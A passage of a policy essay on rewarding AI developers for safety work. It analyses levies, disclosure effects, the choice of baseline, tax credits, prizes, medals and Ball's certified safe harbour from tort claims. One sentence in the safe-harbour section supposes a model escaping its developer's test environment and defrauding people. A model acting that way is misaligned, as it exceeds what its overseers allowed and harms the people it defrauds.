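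The levy also has practical advantages. As Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out, a government that passes the money from one group of firms to another has no financial motive to judge them unfairly. If all three developers join, each gets its $10 million back and would lose it by leaving. That is enough to keep a developer in the scheme only if its safety work costs less than $10 million, which isn't true of the three in this example. A levy may be sensible policy, particularly if taxpayers object to paying AI companies, but it penalises the firm that stays out, so a government that uses one shouldn't call the scheme reward-only.

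### How silence becomes costly

A scheme with no levy can still leave non-participants worse off if it reveals something about them. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, explain how. When a seller can easily prove that its product is good, buyers become suspicious of a seller that offers no proof. In a process economists call unravelling, the better sellers disclose first, which makes the sellers that haven't disclosed look worse and gives the best of them a reason to disclose too.

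Suppose the safety of developers' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. At first they can't tell the products apart, so every developer gets 50. The government then introduces a certificate that states a product's exact quality and costs the developer 10. (Grossman and Milgrom assumed that disclosure was free, and later models added a cost.)

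A developer with quality above 60 gains by certifying, because it keeps more than 50 after paying the 10. Once those developers have certified, the silent ones range from 0 to 60 and buyers pay only 30 for their products. Now every developer above 40 gains by certifying, which lowers the price for silence to 20, and so on. If t is the quality at which a developer is indifferent, the process stops when

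t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20.

Developers with quality above 20 certify. The rest do not, and buyers pay them 10, the average quality of that group. Each of them has lost 40, although no official has taken any action against them.

Many participants also lose. A developer with quality 40 certifies and keeps 30, more than the 10 it would get by staying silent but less than the 50 it had before. Overall, 60% of developers are worse off. The average developer's income falls from 50 to 42 because 80% of them pay 10 for a certificate that has so far only sorted them by quality. The public gains only if developers then improve their products to earn a better certificate, or if customers switch to safer products.

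The full result depends on strong assumptions. Developers have to know how safe their products are, and the certificate has to be accurate. Buyers have to know that the certificate exists and that every developer could get one at the same cost.

Buyers who don't notice a missing certificate weaken the effect. If half of them understand a certificate when they see one but draw no conclusion from silence, they go on paying 50 for uncertified products, and the condition becomes

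t − 10 = ½ × 50 + ½ × t/2, which gives t ≈ 47.

Silent developers now get about 37 on average, so they lose 13 instead of 40. Real people do seem too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who received no information from a sender were not suspicious enough about what the sender was hiding.

The effect is also weaker when firms stay silent for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose half of all developers, good and bad alike, would never certify because their products need unusually expensive tests. Buyers who know this treat silence as weaker evidence of low quality. The other developers certify if their quality is above about 52, and buyers pay about 42 for a silent product. But a developer with quality 90 that can't afford the tests still sees its price drop from 50 to 42.

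The model also assumes that buyers care about what the certificate measures. A company choosing a coding assistant will care whether the assistant leaks its data, but may care much less whether it could help a stranger make a weapon. Buyers may therefore penalise silence least where the harm falls mostly on other people, which is where a reward scheme is most needed. Insurers and judges have more reason to consider that harm, and later sections discuss what they may infer from a firm's absence.

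The risk to non-participants depends partly on how public the reward is. Buyers can't learn who takes part from a confidential tax credit, but they may learn a lot from a public list of participants or a badge on a website. A scheme can't offer the full benefit of recognition without some of this risk, since firms value recognition partly because others don't have it.

### Economists on the baseline

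Whether the silent developers were penalised depends on whether they had a claim to the original price. Buyers were paying 50 for a product with quality 5 only because they didn't know its quality. The developer whose product has quality 90 has a stronger complaint, since buyers were already paying too little for it and now pay even less.

Economists disagree about how much the baseline matters. On one view, the difference between a reward and a penalty of the same size is only a matter of wording, because both give a firm the same incentive. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci illustrate this view with a building contract. A price of $100 with a $9 penalty for finishing late is equivalent to a price of $91 with a $9 bonus for finishing on time.

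They argue that penalty and bonus contracts are no longer equivalent when the customer checks only some of the work. With a 10% chance of a check, the penalty or bonus has to be $90 to have the same effect. A punctual builder then receives exactly $100 under the penalty contract, but under the bonus contract receives $91 if the work isn't checked and $181 if it is. Using bonuses instead of penalties therefore moves the risk from people who break the rules to people who follow them.

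This distinction helps with checking participants, but not with the choice to stay out, because the government always knows who has joined. Suppose it raises every developer's annual registration fee from $1 million to $10 million and gives participants a $9 million discount. The government can call the discount a reward for joining, but a non-participant pays $9 million more than the year before. Everyone would pay the same if the government had kept the $1 million fee and added a $9 million surcharge for staying out. Only a comparison with the old fee shows that the discount scheme is a penalty.

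Galle (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Carrots*, defines a stick as a measure that leaves the firm worse off than under the status quo, and a carrot as one that leaves it better off. He finds sticks usually superior because they take money from people who harm others and bring in public revenue. He considers carrots prone to political abuse because a small group receives the money and taxpayers at large bear the cost. He compares giving in to demands for carrots to paying a blackmailer, since firms may behave worse in the hope that someone will pay them to stop. A laboratory could, for example, put off routine safety work until a credit was available for it. Driesen and Popp (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Subsidies*, report that economists generally see subsidies as a less efficient way to cut greenhouse gases than a broad carbon price.

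De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci agree that sticks work better in simple cases, where everyone's costs are similar and the lawmaker knows them. A large enough threat then makes everyone comply, so nobody is fined. (A lack of fines is therefore no evidence that a scheme is free of penalties.) But they prefer carrots when the lawmaker doesn't know what to expect of each person, or needs much more from some people than from others. In those cases, sticks punish people who can't comply at a reasonable cost.

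Rewards currently suit much AI safety work, because nobody yet knows which practices work best and firms' products differ so much. The case for rewarding simpler duties, such as reporting a serious accident, is weaker because they are easy to specify and cost most developers about the same. The case for rewarding other practices should also weaken as researchers learn which ones work.

The literature also contains a rule of thumb that rewards suit activities that benefit others and penalties suit activities that harm them. This is of limited help because changing the baseline can turn most benefits into harms, as the legal scholar Wendy Gordon observes in a remark quoted by De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci. Testing a model before release benefits the public compared with releasing it untested, but releasing it untested is a harm compared with releasing nothing.

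### Lawyers on the baseline

American constitutional lawyers face the same problem with conditions on government benefits. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. Courts therefore have to decide when an offer puts illegitimate pressure on the recipient.

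One approach uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's distinction between threats and offers. A threat makes a person worse off than they would otherwise expect or deserve to be, while an offer makes them better off. *Allocational Sanctions* (Kreimer 1984) applies this distinction to government benefits and proposes three possible baselines for judging whether someone is worse or better off: history, equality and prediction.

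The three baselines can give different answers. Suppose each AI developer receives a $4 million research credit, and the government then restricts it to developers that join a safety scheme. On the historical baseline, a non-participant is $4 million worse off than before. On the equality baseline, it is worse off than developers that still receive the credit, as it would be with any reward. On the predictive baseline, the answer depends on what the government would have done if it couldn't attach the condition. If it would have abolished the credit for everyone, the non-participant has lost nothing.

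Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, defends a version of the predictive approach, arguing that a threat to do something lawful is coercive only if the threatened act would not have happened had no threat been possible. Withdrawing the credit would be coercive if the government's only reason was to make developers join. This test is appealing in principle, but a court would have to work out what a government would have done if it had been unable to threaten developers, and officials have an obvious motive to say they would have ended the credit anyway.

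Sullivan (1989), in *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Distribution of Liberty*, doubts that the search for a baseline can succeed. A government that owes nobody a benefit can give it or take it away, so there is no normal course of events to measure from. Her main example is the US Supreme Court's decisions on abortion funding. The government paid poor women's medical costs for childbirth but not for abortion, and the Court saw this as a refusal to fund abortion, not a penalty. The women were worse off than if the government had funded all their medical needs, but no worse off than if it had funded none. Sullivan thinks the Court chose no funding as its baseline without defending that choice.

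She would ask instead how a condition shifts power between the government and citizens, and whether it treats people who hold the same right unequally. A condition has more power when the government has displaced the private alternatives. In a safety scheme, the same preference in government contracts therefore matters much more to a company that sells mainly to the military than to one with millions of private customers.

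The Affordable Care Act offered states money to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and threatened to take existing Medicaid funds from states that refused. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress could withhold the new money from those states but couldn't take away their existing funds. *Coercion, Compulsion, and Conditional Spending*, an essay on the decision, argues that withholding a benefit can be a penalty even if the government has no duty to provide it, and that the Medicaid threat probably was one.

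In another case, law schools argued that the government was penalising their speech by withholding research grants from universities that excluded military recruiters. The Court disagreed in 2006, as MTSU recounts in its encyclopedia of the First Amendment. The Court reasoned that Congress could have directly ordered the universities to admit the recruiters.

By that logic, American constitutional law probably offers little protection to a developer that stays out of a safety scheme. Developers do not usually have a constitutional right to decline an audit, and Congress could often require the audit by law. A condition on what a developer publishes might raise a free-speech problem, but the outcome in court would be hard to predict. *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Constitutional Text* describes the case law as lacking a coherent account of when such offers are unlawful.

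A scheme's designer should therefore write the baseline into the statute. The historical baseline is the easiest to check, but its date should fall before the government announced the scheme. Otherwise officials could withdraw a benefit one month and offer it back as a reward the next. The statute could make an exception for benefits that the government had decided by that date to end. This would keep the useful part of the predictive approach without requiring anyone to guess what officials might have done.

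### Where a non-participant can lose

The statute also has to say which losses count. A promise to prevent every loss would be almost impossible to keep, because a reward that strengthens participants may take sales from other firms. That risk depends on the form of the reward. Under Arbel's 10% credit for customers, an uncertified developer with $100 million in sales would have to give up about $10 million to match its certified rivals' prices. A fixed grant for testing doesn't make each sale cheaper, so it gives participants less reason to cut their prices.

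It is more realistic to promise that the government will not itself impose a loss through fees, duties or withdrawn benefits, and to estimate the losses that come through the market. A designer can check for both kinds with these questions:

- Does any fine, fee, licence condition or reporting duty apply only to firms that stay out?
- Do non-participants help to pay for the reward through a levy on the industry?
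- Does joining become a condition of a benefit that firms received before the baseline date, such as a research credit or access to public data?
- Can customers or investors see who has joined, and are they likely to think worse of a firm that hasn't?
- Does the reward lower the price of participants' products, or does it only cover the cost of their safety work?
- Will participants hire so many auditors and safety engineers that other firms have to pay more for them?
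- Could a non-participant lose government contracts for which it was previously able to compete?
- Could a court treat a firm's absence from the scheme as evidence that it was careless?
- Could regulators use the list of participants to choose whom to inspect, or insurers use it to set premiums?
- Might participants refuse to share research with firms outside, or take more risks when competing against them, as in the race models?

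## Choosing a financial reward and setting its size

A scheme that leaves non-participants at their baseline must still offer a reward large enough to persuade other firms to join. The amount needed depends on what each firm gives up by joining, and for an AI developer the largest loss may be time.

### When a firm joins

A firm that cares only about money joins if

reward > cost of the practice + value of the delay it causes.

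The cost here is net of whatever the practice saves the firm. The developer from the first section would spend $10 million on tests that save it $4 million, so its cost is $6 million. A $7 million reward is enough if the tests run while engineers are still working on the model. But if the tests delay the release by ten days, and each day is worth $4.4 million to the firm, the delay adds $44 million to the cost and the reward has to exceed $50 million.

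For the leading developers, delay probably matters more than the cost of the tests. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. If a new model raised revenue of that size by 5%, each day of delay would cost about $9 million in sales. Some of those sales would be postponed rather than lost, but a reward in the tens of millions would still offset only a few days of delay. Financial rewards are therefore better suited to safety work done alongside development, such as research or tests of early versions, than to a pause before release.

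The government has to offer a larger reward if developers doubt they will receive it. If a developer thinks there is only an 80% chance that the government will accept its tests, a $7 million reward is worth $5.6 million to it, and the government would have to offer more than $7.5 million to make the tests worthwhile.

The cost of joining also differs between firms, so a scheme that pays every participant the same amount has to match the highest cost to get every firm to join. If joining would cost four developers $2 million, $6 million, $12 million and $50 million, the scheme would have to pay each of them at least $50 million.

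| Reward per firm | Firms that join | Total public cost | Extra cost of the last firm to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 1 | $3 million | $3 million |
| $7 million | 2 | $14 million | $11 million |
| $13 million | 3 | $39 million | $25 million |
| $51 million | 4 | $204 million | $165 million |

Most of the extra money goes to developers that would have joined for less. Offering each firm its own price would be cheaper, but it would give every firm a reason to exaggerate its costs. If the fourth developer accounts for most of the expected harm, $165 million may still be worth paying, though a government that knows this much about one firm might do better with a mandate.

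### The 25% credit

The most concrete American proposal is *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Developers would get a tax credit worth 25% of their spending on qualifying research in eight areas, including alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values), protection against attacks, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group began asking Republicans in March 2025 to add the measure to that year's budget bill.

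To qualify for the credit, a developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before and publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them. It would also need a public policy on how it will manage risks as its models become more capable. The credit would expire after ten years, which would prompt Congress to review it.

Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, explains the group's proposal with an imaginary developer called Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as the part of Matrix's income that becomes exempt from tax. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, this exemption would save Matrix $2.1 million. A tax credit is normally subtracted from the tax bill, so it would save the full $10 million. The group probably means the larger sum, since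 it calls the measure a credit, but a statute would have to specify which is meant.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, sketches another version, in which a developer deducts an extra 50% of its safety costs from its taxable income. The three versions differ by almost a factor of five:

| Form of the reward | Tax that Matrix saves | Share of its $40 million |
|---|---|---|
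| 25% credit | $10 million | 25% |
| Extra 50% deduction | $4.2 million | 10.5% |
| $10 million of income exempt from tax | $2.1 million | 5.25% |

Even the full 25% credit leaves a firm paying 75 cents of every dollar, so it changes the decision only for research worth between 75 cents and a dollar to the firm per dollar spent. The developer from the first section gets back only 40 cents per dollar of testing, so it would need a credit of more than 60%. A 25% credit would cover $2.5 million of its $6 million net cost.

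#### All of the spending, or only the increase

Under the memo, a firm must spend more than it did the previous year to earn the credit. If Matrix's spending rose from $36 million to $40 million, this condition could mean that it earns the credit on the whole $40 million or only on the extra $4 million.

A credit on the whole amount costs the public $10 million for $4 million of added research, or $2.50 per added dollar. A credit on the increase costs $1 million, or $0.25 per added dollar. Both figures assume that the credit caused the entire increase. If Matrix would have spent $39 million anyway, the credit caused only $1 million of new research, and the cost per added dollar rises to $10 for a credit on the whole amount and $1 for a credit on the increase.

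The credit on the whole amount does discourage some cuts to safety budgets, because it jumps from nothing to $9 million when spending reaches $36 million. If Matrix had planned to cut its safety budget to $28 million, it would gain by spending another $8 million to qualify. Above $36 million, however, both versions add the same 25 cents for each further dollar, so a developer that was already expanding its safety work receives the $9 million for work it would have done anyway.

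A credit on the increase in spending has a different weakness if the increase is always measured from the previous year. Suppose Matrix spends one extra dollar this year only. It earns a credit of 25 cents, but the extra dollar also raises the baseline for next year and reduces next year's credit by 25 cents, so Matrix gains only the use of the 25 cents for a year.

The government could instead fix the bar, for example at average spending in the three years before it announced the scheme, but safety budgets in a growing industry would soon rise above it even without a credit. Comparing with the previous year has the same problem. If Matrix had always planned to double its safety budget to $72 million along with the rest of its spending, a credit on the increase would pay it $9 million for carrying out its plan.

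A better threshold for a fast-growing developer may be the share of its research budget that goes to safety. If Matrix currently spends 2% of that budget on safety, it would earn the credit only on safety spending above that share. It would then earn no credit for expanding safety and capability research at the same pace, but it would have a stronger motive to relabel other research as safety research.

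#### Developers that make losses

A tax credit has no immediate value to a developer that owes no tax. Matrix makes a healthy profit, but a developer with large sales can still lose money because of its computing costs. Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable, meaning the government pays it in cash, or transferable, meaning the developer can sell it to a company that does owe tax. If a buyer pays 92 cents on the dollar, a $10 million credit brings the developer $9.2 million, and the buyer keeps the other $0.8 million of public money, which does nothing for safety. A refundable credit avoids that loss but gives firms with no profits a reason to make false claims. The general US research credit already has a limited form of refundability, since small start-ups can use it against payroll taxes, as the Compute Law Blog explains.

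The sums are also small compared with a leading laboratory's revenue. At the rate Reuters reported for Anthropic, $10 million is about 80 minutes of sales. A reward of that size wouldn't change the laboratory's strategy, although it might help the safety team argue its case in next year's budget.

#### The subsidies that already exist

Safety research also competes with other research that the tax system already supports. *Bad breaks*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that research deductions and credits saved US companies more than $100 billion in 2021. Building a custom machine-learning model often qualifies for the general research credit, which pays 20% of spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simpler method.

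The balance between safety and capability research depends on the gap between their subsidies. If a developer can add a 25% safety credit to the 14% general credit, an extra dollar of capability research costs it 86 cents and an extra dollar of safety research costs 61 cents. If it can claim only one of the credits on safety research, that research costs 75 cents and the gap shrinks from 25 cents to 11. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants its credit to complement the existing incentives, which suggests that developers could claim both.

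General research subsidies may also become more generous. OpenAI has asked for the general credit to cover computing capacity it reserves in data centres, and Leahey supports this change in *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*. Congress did not adopt the safety credit in the July 2025 budget law, but it again let companies deduct research costs immediately (Bloomberg Law, *Fixing the R&D Tax Code Blunder Isn't a Victory, It's a Reset*, 2025). This deduction helps capability research as much as safety research.

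In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question on whether the US or the UK would enact a tax incentive for companies that pass an independent AI security audit before 2029. Neither country appears to have enacted an AI safety credit by late 2026, and the serious federal bills described in the first section would impose compulsory rules.

### The research credit and its precedent

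Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a credit for safety research as part of a larger tax plan. Under a 2025 draft of their article, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would require detailed documentation of safety work and use its experience of checking research claims. The tax scholar Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, reports that the credit would cover alignment research, testing against attacks, staff training and work to make a model's decisions understandable. The government would start with broad spending categories that it can verify and refine them later.

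Narotzki adds that tax authorities may lack the expertise to tell serious safety work from superficial work. An inspector can confirm that a laboratory paid an engineer, but may not know whether the engineer was making the model safer or just more capable. A technical agency could approve each project before it starts, and the IRS could check the spending afterwards. Advance approval would also make the reward worth more to firms by reducing their doubt about whether they will receive it.

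The credit is modelled on the Orphan Drug Act, whose tax credit originally covered 50% of the cost of clinical testing (Congress later halved it). Arbel points out that regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases in the decades after the Act passed. Those approvals can't all be attributed to the Act's tax credit, because the Act also gave the maker of an approved drug seven years of exclusive sales.

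*Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008), by the economist Wesley Yin, provides better evidence. Yin found that the Act led to a lasting increase in new clinical trials for the more common rare diseases, but had a much smaller effect on the rarest ones, which have few patients to buy a drug. The joining condition implies this pattern, because a partial subsidy works only when a project is already close to paying for itself. An AI safety credit might likewise produce plenty of research on stopping chatbots from leaking customers' data, but little on preventing a catastrophe that no customer would pay to avoid.

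In a 2009 paper, Yin found that part of the response came from trials for narrow subdivisions of common diseases, which qualified as rare under the Act. Some of that research was useful, but it shows how firms adapt their work to a definition. Eyal-Cohen's CV (Eyal 2026) lists an unfinished article called *Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall*, so she seems to have her own doubts about how much the drug companies received.

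AI safety also lacks two things that helped the orphan drug credit work. The first is a product to sell when research succeeds, because a laboratory that discovers a safety technique may have to publish it for rivals to use. The second is a pass-or-fail test like drug approval, which nobody has for the safety of an AI system.

### The credit for buyers

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their credit for customers on government rewards for people who buy efficient appliances. Their draft would rely on safety standards from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

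A buyers' credit grows with the developer's sales, so it can attract firms that a research credit can't. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in eligible sales and its customers receive Arbel's 10% credit, worth $200 million. If the developer can raise prices enough to keep a quarter of that, it gains $50 million a year, about what the most reluctant developer above would need to join.

The government, however, pays the same $200 million whether the certificate cost the developer $5 million or $50 million. If every customer of a company with $65 billion in sales qualified, the credit would cost $6.5 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with Arbel's description of it as modest. The credit would also make AI cheaper to use, which is a good idea only if the certificate means the product is safe. Capping the credit for each developer would control the cost but weaken the credit's effect on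 the largest developers.

Both credits raise the question of which company should receive the money when one builds a general model and others adapt it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models such a market, in which the builder's safety training benefits all its customers and each customer can add its own.

In Tsoy's model, subsidising the wrong company can leave total safety unchanged. Suppose each customer wants a total safety level of 100, so when the supplier provides 40, the customer adds 60. If a subsidy leads the supplier to provide 70, the customer cuts its contribution to 30 and the total stays at 100. Subsidising the customers would raise the total. Subsidising the supplier works when the customers are adding nothing, which is more likely if the supplier has many customers.

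Tsoy's model covers frequent, smaller failures such as toxic answers and bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Customers can't easily add to an AI model's protections against helping someone make a biological weapon, and they have little reason to try. For such harms, the developer of the underlying model is still the natural recipient of the reward.

### Taking the money back

In their published article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose recapturing tax benefits from "unsafe developers". Their 2025 draft went further and included escalating tax penalties for non-compliance, according to the abstract reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025). Narotzki says these would include extra tax on developers whose systems cause foreseeable harm, and repayment of earlier tax benefits after a significant safety failure.

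Whether a recapture rule can leave a non-participant below its baseline depends on which benefits the government takes back and who counts as unsafe:

| What the government takes | From whom | Is a non-participant below its baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| The safety credit | A participant that faked its safety research | No |
| The safety credit | A participant whose system causes a serious accident | No |
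| The general research credit | Any developer without a safety certificate | Yes, because it stayed out |
| An extra tax | Any developer whose system causes foreseeable harm | Yes if it causes harm, but not because it stayed out |

A statute can rule out the third case by limiting recapture to money that the scheme itself paid.

Recapture after an accident creates a different problem, because it can leave a participant worse off than if it had never joined. The developer with a net cost of $6 million receives $7 million for its tests. If it then has an accident and repays the $7 million, it ends up $6 million below its baseline, while a non-participant that has the same accident repays nothing. If the chance of an accident is p, joining is worthwhile only when

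7(1 − p) > 6, which simplifies to p < 1/7, or about 14%.

Developers that expect a higher risk stay out, and their tests would be the most valuable. Recapture for fraud doesn't have this effect, because an honest firm can avoid it.

There is still a case for recapture. *Harpaz Reviews Eyal's Taxation as Public Hedging* (Harpaz, 2026) summarises an article in which Eyal-Cohen treats tax incentives as a form of insurance. The government absorbs part of the loss if a subsidised project fails, so the public insures firms that may also harm it. Taxpayers would reasonably object to paying for the safety programme of a company that had just caused a disaster.

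Still, $7 million adds little deterrence if the accident would already cost the company far more in lawsuits and lost customers. It is probably better to recapture rewards only from participants that break the conditions, and to deal with accidents through rules that apply to every developer. Recaptured money is also an unreliable way to fund public research, since there is less of it when firms behave well.

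### Paying for results

A research credit pays the same for a failed project as for a breakthrough. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), a policy brief from the German research institute ZEW, proposes paying for results instead. The European Union would set a series of safety milestones, such as a level of factual accuracy, and pay a fixed sum to the first developer to reach each one. Firms and universities could compete using any technical method.

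The joining condition is harder to meet when most competitors will receive nothing. If five developers have an equal chance of winning and each would have to spend $12 million, the prize must exceed $60 million. A developer with only a 5% chance would need more than $240 million. A prize may therefore attract only the leaders, and one of them may already have passed the milestone with a model it hasn't released.

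Paying the first developer also doesn't make the others adopt its technique. Rehse and colleagues suggest that the EU could require winners to release their models openly, which would spread the technique but also give away a capable model. Milestone payments are therefore better suited to getting developers to discover new safety methods than to getting every developer to follow a known one.

The milestones need careful measurement because a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. For example, if the EU rewarded developers whose models avoid certain words, they could remove the words and leave the harmful content. Rehse and colleagues would have outsiders try to make each model misbehave. Because a model that produces nothing is the safest, they would also require a good score for usefulness, perhaps from public comparisons in which people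 judge answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Their method for setting the prize tries to get honest answers from developers about how much they need:

1. Developers register for the scheme, and the EU asks a random sample of them for the smallest prize that would persuade them to compete.
2. It also asks how much they would pay for advanced computer chips.
3. It offers each developer chips at the price given by another developer that named a similar prize, and ideally requires the developer to buy them.
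4. It sets the prize high enough to attract a critical mass of developers.

The method assumes that developers needing a larger prize also value chips more, because their plans use more computing power. A developer that exaggerates the minimum prize it needs would then have to pay too much for its chips.

Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers might not understand the procedure, or might collude to push up the prize. The procedure may also fail without collusion when there are few developers. If one of the five developers above can raise the prize by $10 million by exaggerating, its expected gain is $2 million, because it has a one-in-five chance of winning. It will exaggerate unless it would lose more than that on the chips. But even a rough estimate might be better than none, and Rehse and colleagues would rather set the prize too high than too low.

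### Medals and rankings

Arbel would also award a presidential medal for safety research, perhaps to three organisations a year, and require the winners to publish some of their safety practices or tools. He bases the medal on the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which Congress created in 1987 and has no cash prize. He cites an analysis commissioned by NIST that estimated the programme's benefits at roughly 820 times its costs.

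That estimate comes from a 2011 study by the economists Albert Link and John Scott, who surveyed organisations that had applied for the award. Applicants are likely to be the organisations that expected to gain most from it. The ratio is also a poor guide to AI safety, because Arbel attributes most of the gains to better business processes. The award only had to encourage changes that would pay for themselves, such as a manufacturer wasting less material, whereas a laboratory doesn't make more money by preventing harm to strangers.

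A medal costs so little that it may be worthwhile anyway, especially if researchers prefer to work for laboratories that have won one. It also puts little pressure on non-participants, because customers learn almost nothing about a developer from its not having won when only three organisations can win each year.

Arbel's proposed public ranking of laboratories is riskier for non-participants, since a laboratory that doesn't enter may appear to have failed. He argues that prestige is harder to fake than a tax claim because a laboratory can't consistently invent technical achievements. But many safety scores rise with capability, so a laboratory could climb a badly designed ranking just by building a more powerful model.

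### How subsidies can misfire

Developers may claim a safety subsidy for capability research by relabelling existing work. Training a model on human feedback, for example, can make it both more useful and less likely to give harmful answers. If a developer relabels $100 million of such work as safety research, a 25% credit pays it $25 million for no additional safety work. Arbel argues that laboratories already have every reason to spend on capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, but relabelling existing work doesn't require an elaborate scheme.

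A credit that covers only the increase in spending doesn't prevent this, since relabelled work looks like new spending. The scheme should therefore require a developer to apply the same definitions to the earlier year's spending. Narrower categories would also help, because the eight areas proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation leave a lot of room for reinterpretation, although the group's publication requirement would let outside researchers see what the public had paid for.

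A subsidy may also attract more firms into a dangerous industry. The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates analysed this problem for pollution in *Taxes versus subsidies* (2012), a chapter of their environmental policy textbook. Suppose ten factories each emit 10 units of pollution, and a subsidy leads each to cut this to 8. If the subsidy also makes the business profitable enough for four more factories to open, total pollution rises from 100 to 112. A tax on pollution would reduce each factory's emissions without attracting new factories.

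A research credit seems unlikely to attract new AI developers. A firm that receives 25 cents for each dollar of safety research still pays the other 75, so the credit would not justify spending billions on building an advanced model. A buyers' credit is more likely to attract new developers because it increases the income from selling AI. The government could exclude firms that enter after the scheme begins, but this would protect existing developers from competition.

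The most serious concern is that public money could speed up the race. In the model by Jensen and two co-authors, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, and a more powerful system may be harder to make safe. When all developers are alike, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if

θ > α/β.

Here α is how strongly safety responds to computing power, β is how strongly performance responds to it, and θ is how strongly gains in performance undermine safety. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. With θ at 1.5, a developer that doubles its computing power for both safety and performance lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16%. With θ at 0.5, the same doubling raises those odds by about 19%.

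Subsidising one developer so heavily that nobody else can compete makes disaster very unlikely in the model, because the winner no longer has to cut corners. Smaller subsidies to a single developer can make disaster more likely. When developers differ in how much they would lose from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the one with less to lose, because if its more cautious rival got the subsidy, the less cautious developer would cut corners to keep up. These results were computed only for selected values, and firms in the model can't enter or leave the race.

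A safety credit differs from the subsidy in the model, which makes computing cheaper for any purpose, but a developer that receives credit for safety work it would have done anyway can spend the money on whatever it likes. A credit on Matrix's entire safety budget would pay $10 million for $4 million of additional research, leaving it $6 million to spend on making its models more powerful. A credit on only the increase would pay $1 million, so Matrix would have to take the other $3 million from its profits or the rest of its budget.

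## Offering legal protection as the reward

A government can also reward a developer by limiting what other people can sue it for. This costs the treasury little and gives the developer no cash to spend on computing power. The cost falls on injured people who would otherwise have won compensation.

The protection mainly concerns tort law, under which people sue whoever has wrongfully harmed them. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that few other American rules yet govern how developers build and release advanced models. Courts have begun to hear the first large group of tort cases against AI developers, including some over suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable firm would have.

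### Three strengths of protection

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers. The hospital sues the developer for not testing the model properly, and the developer replies that it met a recognised safety standard. How much this protects the developer depends on the law.

The weakest form of protection lets a developer present compliance with the standard as evidence of care, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* shows that most American courts already allow this without a special statute, so a scheme that offered only this would give developers almost nothing new.

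A rebuttable presumption gives stronger protection, because the court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the hospital proves otherwise. But the hospital would have to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case anyway, so the presumption may add little unless the statute also requires unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

With a full safe harbour, the hospital loses even if it proves that the developer was careless. Legislatures usually make exceptions for worse conduct, such as recklessness. They can also write the safe harbour as an affirmative defence, so that the developer has to prove it met the conditions.

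### Ball's proposal

The most detailed plan for a full safe harbour comes from a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would have private organisations certify developers under government supervision:

1. A legislature authorises a commission to license private certifiers that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
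2. Each certifier publishes its own safety and security standards. One might specialise in models that anyone can download, for example.
3. A developer that wants protection chooses a certifier, which audits it once a year.
4. The certified developer becomes immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. It loses this immunity if its own conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
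6. The certifier can withdraw protection from a developer that stops meeting the standards.
7. The commission audits the certifiers and can revoke the licence of one that was negligent, which ends the protection of every developer it certified.

The threat of revoking a certifier's licence is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient certifier. Ball expects a developer to avoid a lax certifier because a disaster at another client could lead to revocation, and the developer would then lose its own immunity. But if one certifier covered several of the largest developers, the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once. It would be easier to make certifiers post a bond, part of which they would forfeit after each serious failure.

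The immunity covers only misuse by others. If a model escaped from its developer's test environment and defrauded people, the developer would still be liable. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would continue to apply.

A developer that doesn't opt in stays under ordinary tort law, with no fine and no new duties. Ball presents this as a test of the scheme, because developers that think the courts would treat them better can stay out.

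He argues that tort law is a poor way to police misuse of a technology with so many uses. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a telephone, and almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable in some sense. He also worries that juries without technical knowledge would set the first safety standards.

The comparison with phone companies is weaker than it looks because many of the industries with this protection are, as Ball acknowledges, among the most heavily regulated in America. They received immunity alongside compulsory rules, whereas his certificate is optional. His argument would also justify protecting every developer, since juries are no better at judging uncertified ones, but if every developer were immune, none would have a reason to seek a certificate.

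### Texas, Colorado and the bills in Congress

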